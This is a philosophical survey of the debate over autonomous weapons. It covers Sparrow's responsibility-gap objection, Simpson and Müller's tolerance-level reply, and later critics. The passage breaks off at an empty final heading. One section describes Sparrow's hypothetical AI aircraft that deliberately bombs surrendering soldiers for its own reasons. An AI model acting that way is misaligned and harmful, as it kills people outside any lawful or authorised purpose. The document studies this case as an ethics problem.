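# Simpson and Müller's tolerance-level argument for permitting autonomous weapons

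## Sparrow's argument of 2007 that no one could answer for a robot's war crime

The tolerance-level argument is a defence of using autonomous weapons in war, even though such weapons will sometimes kill civilians with no one to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made it in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), where they set two conditions. A force that includes the weapons must expose enemy civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. Commentators often shorten this to "permissible once the error rate falls below that of human soldiers", which drops the second condition and treats the first as sufficient, although Simpson and Müller call it only necessary.

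The term "tolerance level" comes from engineering, where it means the degree of reliability a system has to meet. Simpson and Müller developed their argument in reply to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that armies must not use autonomous weapons because no one could justly be held responsible for what the weapons did.

### Autonomous weapons, just war and blame

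An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban, classifies robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. One with a human "on the loop" acts alone while an operator watches and can override it, and one with the human "out of the loop" acts without that oversight. The report also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too limited to matter. It excludes the Phalanx, a naval gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, because it classes the gun as automatic, meaning that the gun runs through a fixed routine in a structured setting.

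Philosophers often use "autonomy" to include moral agency and free will, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin observed in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017). Sparrow has something close to this in mind. He discusses a machine that acts on reasons that depend on its own internal states, and that can revise those states as it learns. He thinks a missile that merely finds its own way to a target raises no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

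Just war theory is the tradition that judges when a state may go to war and how its forces may fight. According to Seth Lazar's *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017), it traditionally requires soldiers to aim only at combatants and to keep the harm they unintentionally do to others in proportion to the military objective. Consequences therefore matter, but they do not settle everything. As *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) points out, a state that has no just cause may not go to war, even when fighting would do more good than any alternative. Similarly, non-combatants have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, and an army cannot justify killing them merely because more lives would be saved elsewhere. Philosophers call such a view non-aggregative.

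Being responsible for a death here means not only having caused it but also being someone from whom others can properly demand an explanation, and perhaps compensation. Blame also requires fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company that sells a valuable drug knowing that it will seriously harm a few patients. The company is responsible for those injuries and may owe the patients compensation, but if the drug is as safe as morality requires, no one deserves blame. Sparrow does not make this distinction. For him, holding someone morally responsible is the same as treating them as someone it is appropriate to blame or praise, and so to punish or reward.

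### Matthias and the machines that learn

Before Sparrow wrote about weapons, Andreas Matthias had raised a broader worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that machines could cause harm for which no one is responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual how it will behave, and so controls it and is responsible for the outcome. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

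Learning machines do not fit this division. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses the record to pick its route. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was appropriate, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle based its decision on data it collected after landing. More careful programming would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error in use has to make errors to improve. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it.

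Matthias also did not think that good statistics would close the gap. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, a lift that has adapted to the building's traffic may still strand an executive on the 34th floor, and the figure does not help settle who should answer for it. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warning, though that is different from being responsible for the particular failure. He did not want society to give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, and held that morality and law would have to adapt.

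### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one could answer for a war crime committed by a robot. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and made it clear that they wish to surrender. There is no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the bombing would frighten other troops, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

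His argument that there is no satisfactory answer runs as follows.

1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.
3. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, its designers are not responsible, unless they were negligent.
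4. The commander who ordered its use is not responsible either.
5. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
6. There are no other candidates.
7. So it is wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. He regards accepting responsibility for a killing as a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues that the rules of war must apply to someone, because a ban on attacking civilians has no force if nobody is answerable for keeping it. Finally, he gives the consequentialist reason that without identifiable culprits there could be no prosecutions, and armies would behave worse.

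The second premise depends on the word "typically". Sparrow concedes that any war will involve accidents for which no one could justly be held responsible, and he treats them as regrettable failures to meet the standard. He objects to a means of fighting that routinely produces such deaths. He believes this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides whom they kill.

Sparrow gives no separate defence of the sixth premise. He considers only three candidates for responsibility and leaves out the ministers and senior officers who chose to acquire the weapon.

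Sparrow argues that the designer of an autonomous weapon would not be responsible for its war crimes. If the manufacturer has warned the buyer that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, an autonomous system can, by definition, make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and the more it learns from its surroundings, the less its conduct reflects the original program. He compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

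The armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, and there is a precedent for this. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the comparison may be close enough if autonomy amounts only to unpredictability. But he thinks this is an odd way to treat weapons whose promoters advertise them as smarter and more accurate than older ones. Unlike older weapons, they choose their own targets, so the commander's orders influence what they do without determining it. Sparrow concludes that at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the machine's choice.

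Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this test. One that did would be a moral person, and its destruction should trouble us as much as a soldier's death. Sending it to war would therefore defeat the purpose of keeping soldiers out of danger.

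Sparrow argues that a machine can have enough autonomy to absolve the humans but too little to be answerable itself. This is his reply to the objection that the third and fourth premises need a machine with full human autonomy, which would be responsible for its actions and so make the fifth premise false. When something has little or no autonomy, whoever sets it in motion is responsible for what it does, while full moral agents are responsible for themselves. Between the two, Sparrow places agents such as child soldiers, whose actions no longer belong to those who sent them out, but who do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects robot weapons to enter this middle region and stay there for the foreseeable future. Sparrow's gap is narrower than Matthias's because, as Simpson and Müller note, Matthias needs only a system that adapts and so becomes hard to predict, while Sparrow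 needs one that acts for reasons.

Sparrow considers stipulating that the commander is always responsible, but objects that this would be unjust to officers, who would risk punishment for things they could not control. He therefore concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who has to answer for them.

Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the difficulty, but Sparrow did not expect the requirement to last. Combat is getting faster than human reactions, an enemy can jam the link between weapon and operator, and a state whose weapons need no approval would have an advantage over one that requires it.

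The argument depends most on its premise about the commander, which is also its least secure. Sparrow shows that an officer may lack control over a particular choice of target. This does not by itself show that the officer is not responsible for the death, because the officer did control whether the machine flew at all. The case differs from that of artillery because the machine in some sense "could" have chosen otherwise, and Sparrow admits that this sense must remain "somewhat mysterious".

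### Why fewer deaths would not be an answer

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the best-known defence of autonomous weapons at the time, Arkin argued instead that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It feels no anger or fear, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported having mistreated non-combatants. In the same survey, 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

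These figures show how far soldiers fall short, but they are no evidence that a machine would do better. Arkin acknowledged this. His list of "daunting problems" still to solve includes telling combatants from non-combatants and making it clear who is responsible.

Even if Arkin is right, and robots would wrongly kill sixty civilians in a war where human soldiers would have killed a hundred, Sparrow can still ask who is responsible for each of the sixty deaths. His first premise makes no exception for armies that kill fewer people, and he never claimed that robots would be less reliable than soldiers. Simpson and Müller class defences like Arkin's as consequentialist and think they do not meet the objection, because Sparrow shares just war theory's assumption that total welfare is not decisive.

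Critics also disputed whether there would be any saving. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that we could not rely on machines ever to tell civilians from combatants as well as human soldiers do. Their sensors might establish that something is a human being but little more. The laws of war define a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which is hard to turn into code, and the machines lacked the common sense to fill the gap. Sharkey's example was the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal it cannot match to a friendly source, then dives on the radar. It cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. Sharkey also objected that Arkin's proposed software relied entirely on perception systems that others had yet to build.

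Sharkey's judgement was about the technology of 2012, and better technology could overturn it. His point about accountability, however, does not depend on sensors. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly answer for a robot's mistake, while Sharkey sees too many possible culprits, including the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the policymakers, and no clear way to decide between them. An investigation or a better rule might solve Sharkey's problem, but neither would help if Sparrow is right.

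### From philosophy to the campaign for a ban

Human Rights Watch brought the argument to a wider public in November 2012, in a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report considers whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot could be held responsible. It quotes Sparrow on why blaming the programmer would be unfair, and adds legal obstacles to the moral ones he raised. A commander would be liable for deploying the weapon recklessly, but could hardly prevent a crime by a machine designed to run without human control. A programmer would be criminally liable only for intentionally causing the unlawful act. Victims, who are often poor and displaced, would have to sue the manufacturer themselves in a foreign court.

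Simpson and Müller cite the report as a prominent example of a policy case built on Sparrow's objection, but the report uses the objection differently. Its main concern is protecting civilians, and it values accountability as a way to deter future crimes and give victims retributive justice. The deterrence point, unlike Sparrow's premise, is open to the kind of reply Arkin makes: if the weapons did kill fewer civilians, the loss of deterrence would matter less.

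The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition for a ban, began work in April 2013. That November, the 117 states parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. The organisation's later report, *Mind the Gap* (2015), is entirely about who would be responsible if a robot broke the law.

Anyone who wanted to defend the weapons and also keep just war theory therefore could not rely on Arkin's argument from numbers. They had to show either that a human is responsible for the machine's killings, or that an army may sometimes use a weapon knowing that it will kill innocent people with no one to blame. The second option required reasons that each civilian at risk could accept.

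## The reply of 2015: who is to blame when a weapon fails

Simpson and Müller attempt both, beginning with the claim that humans remain responsible for what a nearly autonomous weapon does.

### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Sparrow had compared robot weapons to child soldiers, because he thought no one could be held responsible for the killings either commits. Simpson and Müller agree that some killings by children leave no one responsible. Their example is the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, no one was fully responsible for the death.

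Child soldiers are different because adults arm them. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and the lieutenants who helped him responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony's purposes were criminal, but they do not think his responsibility depends on that. Driving is permissible, yet someone who gives a learner the car keys and fails to accompany them is negligent and is responsible if the learner crashes, even if the learner could nearly drive. In the same way, they argue, those who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are responsible for its unjust killings. Those responsible will usually include the senior officers and politicians whom Sparrow left out.

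The analogy works well for careless armies, but it is less clear that it holds for an army that tests a weapon thoroughly and uses it only where it has proved reliable, because Kony and the car's owner are responsible for what they themselves did wrong. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, Oimann (2023) separates "easy" cases, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to target civilians, from "hard" ones, in which the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Sparrow is concerned with the hard cases, in which no one can be charged with negligence.

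In the driving example, responsibility for the learner's driving moves from the instructor to the learner once the learner passes the test. A robot that passes its tests does not become responsible for anything, so if the army's responsibility rested on negligence alone, it would end at that point and no one would take it over.

Still, the reply shows that a machine's being nearly autonomous does not by itself excuse the people who send it out. Only the care they took could excuse them. A careful army also differs from the parents in the Bulger case, because it will know from testing roughly how often the weapon attacks the wrong people. It knows that some civilians will die, yet it may not be negligent. Simpson and Müller use an approach from engineering to assign responsibility and blame in that situation.

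### Bridges, floods and a malaria drug

Setting a system's tolerance level requires weighing the cost of designing and building it against its value and the expected losses from its failure. It also requires considering who would suffer those losses, because the people at risk are not always the people who benefit. The tolerance level for a bridge might require it to stand for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, through earthquakes of up to 5.0 on the Richter scale, and under vehicles of up to five tons.

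The engineer must design and build to the specification, a public inspector must check the work, and drivers must obey the posted limits. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck that is over the limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. If the legal standard is laxer than morality requires and the engineer could not be expected to know this, the responsibility is public.

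But suppose the bridge falls in a flood of a size expected only once in 300 years. A bridge strong enough to survive it would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere, so nobody should have built one. Simpson and Müller conclude that the resulting deaths are tragic but no one's fault, like a death from lightning.

Simpson and Müller call a failure "inside" the tolerance level if the standard should have excluded it, as when a bridge built for five tons gives way under four. Someone is to blame for such a failure. A failure is "outside" the level if the standard did not require anyone to prevent it, as with the flood, and there may then be no one to blame. These terms are easy to misread because they almost reverse ordinary usage, in which a part that is "outside tolerance" is faulty.

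An inspector can usually tell which kind of failure brought down a particular bridge, but this may be impossible with a drug. Mefloquine protects against malaria but makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 should hallucinate. If a patient called Andy does, a regulator can't tell from his case alone whether the drug is meeting the standard. That depends on how many other people took it, how many of them hallucinated, and how well it protected them all. Regulators therefore license a drug based on its record across a population, whereas they inspect large bridges one at a time.

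Standards of this kind are common. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) draw a comparison with the "acceptable quality limits" used in manufacturing, under which a factory might deliver batches with up to 2.5% defective goods. They note that one could, by the same reasoning, call a diagnostic program that misses 2.5% of cancers acceptable and say that no one did wrong when it missed one.

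The drug example also led Simpson and Müller to limit their claim. In the flood example, no one is responsible at all, whereas a drug company is responsible for side effects even when it is blameless. They therefore say only that when a failure falls outside the tolerance level, no one is *to blame* for it, leaving aside anyone who created the conditions that caused it. They reason that people do not deserve blame for failing to do what morality did not require of them, and the tolerance level is the reliability that morality requires. This makes the claim true almost by definition, so the substantive question is where the level should be.

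Sometimes failure would be so serious that the only acceptable tolerance level is a strict one, which permits no failures. Under a strict moral standard, someone is to blame for every failure unless they have an excuse. Under a strict legal standard, someone is liable for every failure, even if they did nothing wrong. Because any system can fail, the owner of a system held to a strict standard takes on a further legal, financial or moral risk, which may make the project not worth pursuing.

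### Which killings leave no one to blame

The tolerance level for an autonomous weapon includes how reliably it must attack only combatants. Simpson and Müller divide the duties much as they do for a bridge. Public authorities must regulate how companies design and make the weapons, because the civilians at risk have not consented to the risk. If they fail to regulate, they are to blame for killings inside the tolerance level. Engineers must build the weapon to the standard, and if they do not, they are to blame for unjust killings inside the level. Commanders may use the weapon only in the conditions that the standard assumes, and they are to blame for killings that result from using it outside them. Critics have since questioned whether standards for bridges suit systems that learn.

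If the tolerance level is not strict, no one is to blame for the killings of non-combatants that fall outside it. Simpson and Müller call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap".

The victims still had a right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson to explain how a killing can override such a right without being wrong. If it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a side track, where it kills one, then turning it *infringes* that worker's right but does not *violate* it. A violation is an infringement that ought not to have happened. Simpson and Müller count a killing in war as unjust only if it violates the victim's right, and they suggest that a killing outside the tolerance level could infringe that right without violating it.

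The trolley case shows only that an infringement can be permissible. It cannot justify the robot's killings, because the usual reason for turning the trolley is that five lives outweigh one, and Simpson and Müller have agreed not to argue from totals.

They also limit the gap to weapons with less autonomy than those Sparrow considers, and they conjecture that the boundary lies where a system begins to choose its own ends. Below that boundary, programmers have set the ends and the machine only works out how to pursue them. Once a system chooses its own ends, its engineers may lose the control they would need to be responsible, as parents eventually do over their children. This fits awkwardly with their earlier claim that near-autonomy never excuses whoever deploys a weapon. They say their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, but the argument is stronger for a weapon that mistakes a tractor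 for a tank than for Sparrow's aircraft, which acts for its own reasons.

Simpson and Müller suppose that a permissible weapon might attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. The calculation that follows is not theirs. If the weapons attacked 1,000 combatants and every attack killed, the allowance would be ten non-combatant deaths. Ten deaths would therefore be within the allowance, which Simpson and Müller call being outside the tolerance level. No one would be to blame for any of them, as long as everyone did their duty.

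Now suppose that 25 die. The weapons have breached the standard, and someone may be to blame for the fact that fifteen too many people died. But nothing distinguishes those fifteen from the other ten. Each death, like Andy's hallucination, could have happened whether or not the weapon met the standard. Investigators might establish that the engineers cut corners, but they could not tell any particular family that their relative would otherwise have lived.

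Fifteen non-combatant deaths would not prove a breach of the standard, because they could be due to chance. If the errors were independent, weapons that exactly met the standard would still kill 15 or more non-combatants about one time in twelve, and 25 or more less than once in 10,000 times. But copies of a weapon that run the same software may all make the same mistake. The errors would then come in clusters, so investigators would have to examine the software as well as count the deaths.

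This is a problem for anyone who shares Sparrow's view that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why. The problem is smaller when the breach concerns where or how someone used the weapon. If a commander sends a weapon licensed for open desert into a town, the commander is to blame for each person it wrongly kills there.

### Whether an unfilled gap is bad in itself

Simpson and Müller compare some of these deaths to deaths in a flood, but an autonomous system differs from a flood in an important way, which List (2021) emphasises in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. It acts, in the sense that its own goals and beliefs about the world guide its behaviour. List, a philosopher who works on the responsibility of companies and other groups, expects gaps in responsibility even if operators, developers, owners and regulators were all diligent. Any responsibility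 they bear may still be less than that of a human who had done the same thing.

List would therefore allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have made them capable of moral agency or an agreement transfers liability for their actions to someone else. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the first option requires too much of current technology, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. He also argues that a transfer agreement fills the gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the accepting group responsible.

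Lang and colleagues side with List and describe Simpson and Müller as willing to tolerate gaps if a technology's overall benefits are great enough. This is not quite right, because Simpson and Müller look for a benefit to the people who bear the risk. But they do reject List's starting point. Müller's overview *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats that we do not assume someone is responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how to distribute risk.

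Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies that there is a gap to fill, arguing that commanders have enough control to be responsible. He counts a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would reliably bring it about and it would not occur without that order. Suppose that a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and it bombs a particular vehicle. The commander controlled whether anyone in the region faced the risk of being bombed, but not the bombing of that vehicle, because in similar circumstances the same order might have led the weapon to bomb something else or nothing.

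Himmelreich thinks that control over a risk is enough to make someone responsible. If a killer uses a machine that picks one of two captives at random and kills that one, we do not excuse the killer just because chance selected the victim. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. In another case, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head has to answer for taking the risk, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

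On this view, someone in a careful army is responsible, which the child-soldier analogy could not show. The view is also compatible with Simpson and Müller's gap, since the responsible commander may be blameless. Strictly speaking, Himmelreich thinks the commander is responsible for the risk, and he identifies no one who is responsible for the particular death.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and concludes that the commander can also be blamed, because the commander chose to activate a weapon that would foreseeably make errors. But choice and foresight are not enough for blame. The drug company also chose to sell a product it knew would harm some patients, and it may still be blameless.

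Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and he owes the child's parents an explanation. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything the duty required. When an autonomous system kills someone, this may include its engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives. Holding them all to account is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary. Like Himmelreich, Kiener leaves open whether anyone is to blame until an inquiry finds fault.

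In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, Rivers (2026) objects that Kiener does not explain why someone who has fully discharged a duty should still have anything to answer for. Rivers would ask instead whether the person could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. On this test, someone researching armed drones should answer for faulty code of theirs that ends up in a weapon, but a cancer researcher should not. This still leaves many people answerable and, if they all took reasonable care, none to blame.

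Rivers also challenges the assumption that it is better for someone to be responsible. In one pair of cases, you wake from a coma and learn that the person who injured you either was having a psychotic episode or freely and knowingly chose to hurt you. In both cases the attacker has since died, and everything else is the same. Rivers would prefer the first. In another pair, the pilot of a remotely controlled drone massacres civilians, either during a psychotic episode or deliberately. If respect for the victims required a responsible killer, the deliberate massacre would be more respectful, which seems absurd.

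Rivers's pairs of cases do not isolate responsibility, because the responsible agent in each pair is also malicious. A better test would compare two faultless killings, one that an official has to explain to the family and one that nobody has to explain. Many people would prefer the first, and Rivers's cases give no reason not to. The cases do count against Sparrow's view, which equates responsibility with blame, because wishing that someone were to blame for a death means wishing that someone had done wrong. If Sparrow asked only for someone who must answer for the death, Himmelreich's commander might be enough.

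There are also practical reasons to want someone to be responsible. One is that commanders and manufacturers might otherwise take less care. Rivers replies that in the case at issue everyone has taken reasonable care and the weapon is more reliable than the average human pilot. This is true by stipulation, but real armies may need the incentive. Simpson and Müller acknowledge in a footnote that a legally strict tolerance level might do much to reduce unjust deaths even if morality does not require one.

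Rivers argues that the real gap is in compensation. Those who make, sell and use autonomous weapons owe reparation to the people the weapons wrongly harm, even when they are not at fault, and international private law does not adequately enforce this duty. Rivers proposes making armed forces liable for their weapons roughly as employers are for their staff, which would involve treating the weapons as legal persons. Rivers also proposes extending manufacturers' strict liability for their products.

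Simpson and Müller remark that a blameless drug company may owe its patients compensation, which suggests the same conclusion, though they do not extend the remark to weapons. If selling a drug that will harm a few people is enough to make a company owe compensation, fielding a weapon that will kill a few civilians should be enough too. All 25 families would then have the same claim, so it would matter less that no inquiry could tell which 15 deaths were excess.

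## The reply of 2015: when the risk to civilians is fair

So far, Simpson and Müller have only supposed that the tolerance level may permit some errors. They still need to show that such a standard is fair to the people who may die because of it.

### The case for allowing no errors

People who cross a bridge choose to do so, expect to benefit, and accept the small risk of collapse along with the other risks of travel. Enemy civilians have not consented to an autonomous weapon and seem to gain nothing from it. It exposes them to a new risk of death, and no compensation could make up for that. The country that sends the weapon in place of its soldiers seems to have protected them by moving their risk onto the other side's civilians. This would be unfair even if those soldiers had done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

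Simpson and Müller compare this to the arrival of cars in a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, the children's book about talking animals. Only Toads have cars, while Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers never agreed to the risk of being run over, and they gain nothing from the Toads' driving. Whenever a car hits a pedestrian, someone is to blame, usually a Toad. If everyone drove, each could accept the risk from others in return for imposing the same risk on them. When only one side in a war has autonomous weapons, the other side's civilians get no such exchange.

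### Four policies for twenty million people

To make the objection precise, Simpson and Müller use a principle from Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008). Contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. They compare people's complaints one against one, so small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave harm to one.

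Lenman's Precaution Thesis is that anyone who imposes a risk on others must take all reasonable precautions against harming them, and must do so in a way that could be justified to each person at risk by reasons that person has. Lenman illustrates this with a population of 20 million, each of whom has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying if no one intervenes. He compares two interventions, E and F, to which Simpson and Müller add G and H.

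| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

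Policy F would save nine more lives than E, but one million people would face five times their original risk. The only justification for this is that other people would be safer, which gives those one million no reason of their own to accept the policy. F therefore fails the Precaution Thesis.

Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Half the population faces no risk, and the other half faces half its original risk, as it would under E. H is fairer than G because it spreads the risk equally across everyone, with the same number of deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that the Precaution Thesis requires H wherever H is possible.

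In the case for a strict tolerance level, autonomous weapons count as an example of F, in which one group faces more danger so that another can face less. Simpson and Müller reply that these weapons can be an example of G.

### The all-human army as the baseline

The weapons look like F only if we compare a war in which they are used with peacetime. Without them, the civilians would still be in a war, and human soldiers also kill civilians unjustly. Simpson and Müller use r1 for the civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and r2 for their risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. If r2 is lower than r1, the civilians do benefit from the weapons.

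Their analogy is a valley where floods sometimes drown people. The council builds a dam, and the villagers face a new danger, that it will collapse. As long as the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods were, they are better off in the respect that matters.

If r2 is below r1, one side's soldiers escape their risk and the other side's civilians face less risk, as in G. Simpson and Müller think that H is unavailable, because the technology can remove soldiers from the battlefield but not civilians. Rejecting G because it is unequal would mean refusing to make some people safer unless everyone could be made safer. They point out that this would rule out rescues like Oskar Schindler's, who saved some Jews from the Holocaust but could not save them all.

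However, something closer to H may be possible. Van Goozen (2021), in *Distributing the Harm of Just Wars*, argues that combatants and enemy non-combatants should share the risk of harm equally. An army might make civilians safer still by sending soldiers into the area to confirm each target before the weapon fires, which would return some of the risk to the soldiers. The Precaution Thesis seems to favour this, but Simpson and Müller do not discuss it.

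### The two conditions

Simpson and Müller conclude that the tolerance level must meet two conditions, and that the stricter of them sets the level.

1. r2 must be lower than r1. If the weapons increase enemy civilians' risk of unjust death, an army may not use them.
2. r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Suppose a human army exposes each civilian to a risk of 100 in a million. A weapon that reduces this to 60 is better than human soldiers, but still impermissible if engineers could build one that reduces it to 30. If the best weapon they can build would raise the risk to 110, the army may not use any version. If they can build one that never makes errors that endanger civilians, they must build it.

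It is unclear how much a state has to spend on reducing the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller let cost count when setting the standard for a bridge, but the phrase "technologically feasible" seems to leave it out. However, they also describe the requirement as taking reasonable precautions, and say the gap between r1 and r2 should be as great as is "reasonably possible". On that reading, a state could refuse a very expensive improvement that would save a few more civilians.

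Simpson and Müller also reject what the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls the "priority of combatants", the view that soldiers may increase the risk to enemy civilians to reduce the risk to themselves. They note that rejecting it makes their task harder. If the view were correct, an army could sometimes use autonomous weapons even when r2 was higher than r1.

Meeting both conditions would not settle whether an army may use the weapons. Leaders might go to war too readily if their own soldiers were safe, and they could do so without the public consent that mass mobilisation tends to require. Soldiers could no longer hinder an unjust war by refusing to fight in it. Living under the weapons might also cause so much psychological harm that using them would be disproportionate. Simpson and Müller leave all these questions open.

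### Whether the baseline is fair

The dam analogy is imperfect because the council did not cause the floods, whereas the army would be the source of the danger with or without the new weapons. The army offers civilians relief from a threat that it would otherwise pose itself.

Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) contains a version of this objection. Defenders of drones had claimed that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that this preference may be rational but does not justify the strikes, because the civilians' consent is in effect coerced. They must accept one danger or face a worse one, and they may have done nothing to cause the war.

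Whether this is coercion depends on whether the army would be entitled to send its soldiers. If its war is just and the operation is necessary and proportionate, the army may impose r1, and substituting a smaller risk gives the civilians no new complaint. If its war is unjust, the civilians are entitled not to be exposed to any risk from it, and using safer weapons would reduce the wrong but not make it permissible. Simpson and Müller can accept this, since they claim only that their conditions are necessary, not that they are sufficient. But their baseline then justifies the weapons only in wars that an army may fight even without them.

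Another problem with r1 is that it includes killings that soldiers should never have committed. The more often an army's soldiers murder civilians, the easier it is for a machine to do better. Sparrow argues that the right standard may be perfection, because human soldiers can refrain from deliberate and negligent attacks on civilians. Soldiers who carelessly kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. Simpson and Müller could answer that civilians have to face soldiers as they are. But if proper training would make an army's soldiers less dangerous to civilians, the army should compare the weapons with properly trained soldiers.

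Autonomous weapons can also be compared with the remotely piloted drones that many armies already use. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that states must use autonomous weapons once these comply with the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does. This would spare soldiers and drone pilots psychological harm and guilt. But it would not make civilians who already live under drones any safer, because the new weapons need only match the old ones. If drones are safer for civilians than ground troops are, Simpson and Müller's comparison with an all-human force could permit an autonomous weapon that is more dangerous to civilians than the drones it replaces. Their feasibility requirement would exclude such a weapon only if the requirement covers weapons with human pilots.

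Cheaper weapons may also lead to more attacks. For example, soldiers might make 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill two civilians per hundred attacks, or 20 in all. Autonomous weapons might wrongly kill only one per hundred, but if their low price leads the army to make 3,000 attacks, 30 civilians die. The risk to civilians has risen by half even though the error rate has halved. Simpson and Müller define r1 and r2 as risks to people, not as errors per attack, so their test gives the right answer here if the army counts all the attacks that the weapons make possible.

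Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war, argued in May 2025 that designers of autonomous weapons value speed and volume, and that the weapons could make war more violent. They cite Project Maven, an American system that sifts data to suggest targets. An operator using it could approve as many as 80 targets an hour. Because a human still approves each target, the example shows how software can speed up killing rather than what fully autonomous weapons would do.

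The test works less well for wars that would not happen without the weapons. If a government would not risk its soldiers in a war, the civilians' alternative to the machines is peace, and r1 describes an invasion that would never have taken place. Simpson and Müller treat the danger of easier wars as a separate question. But for these civilians, that danger undermines the comparison the argument relies on, because the weapons create the danger instead of reducing it.

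### Averages and individuals

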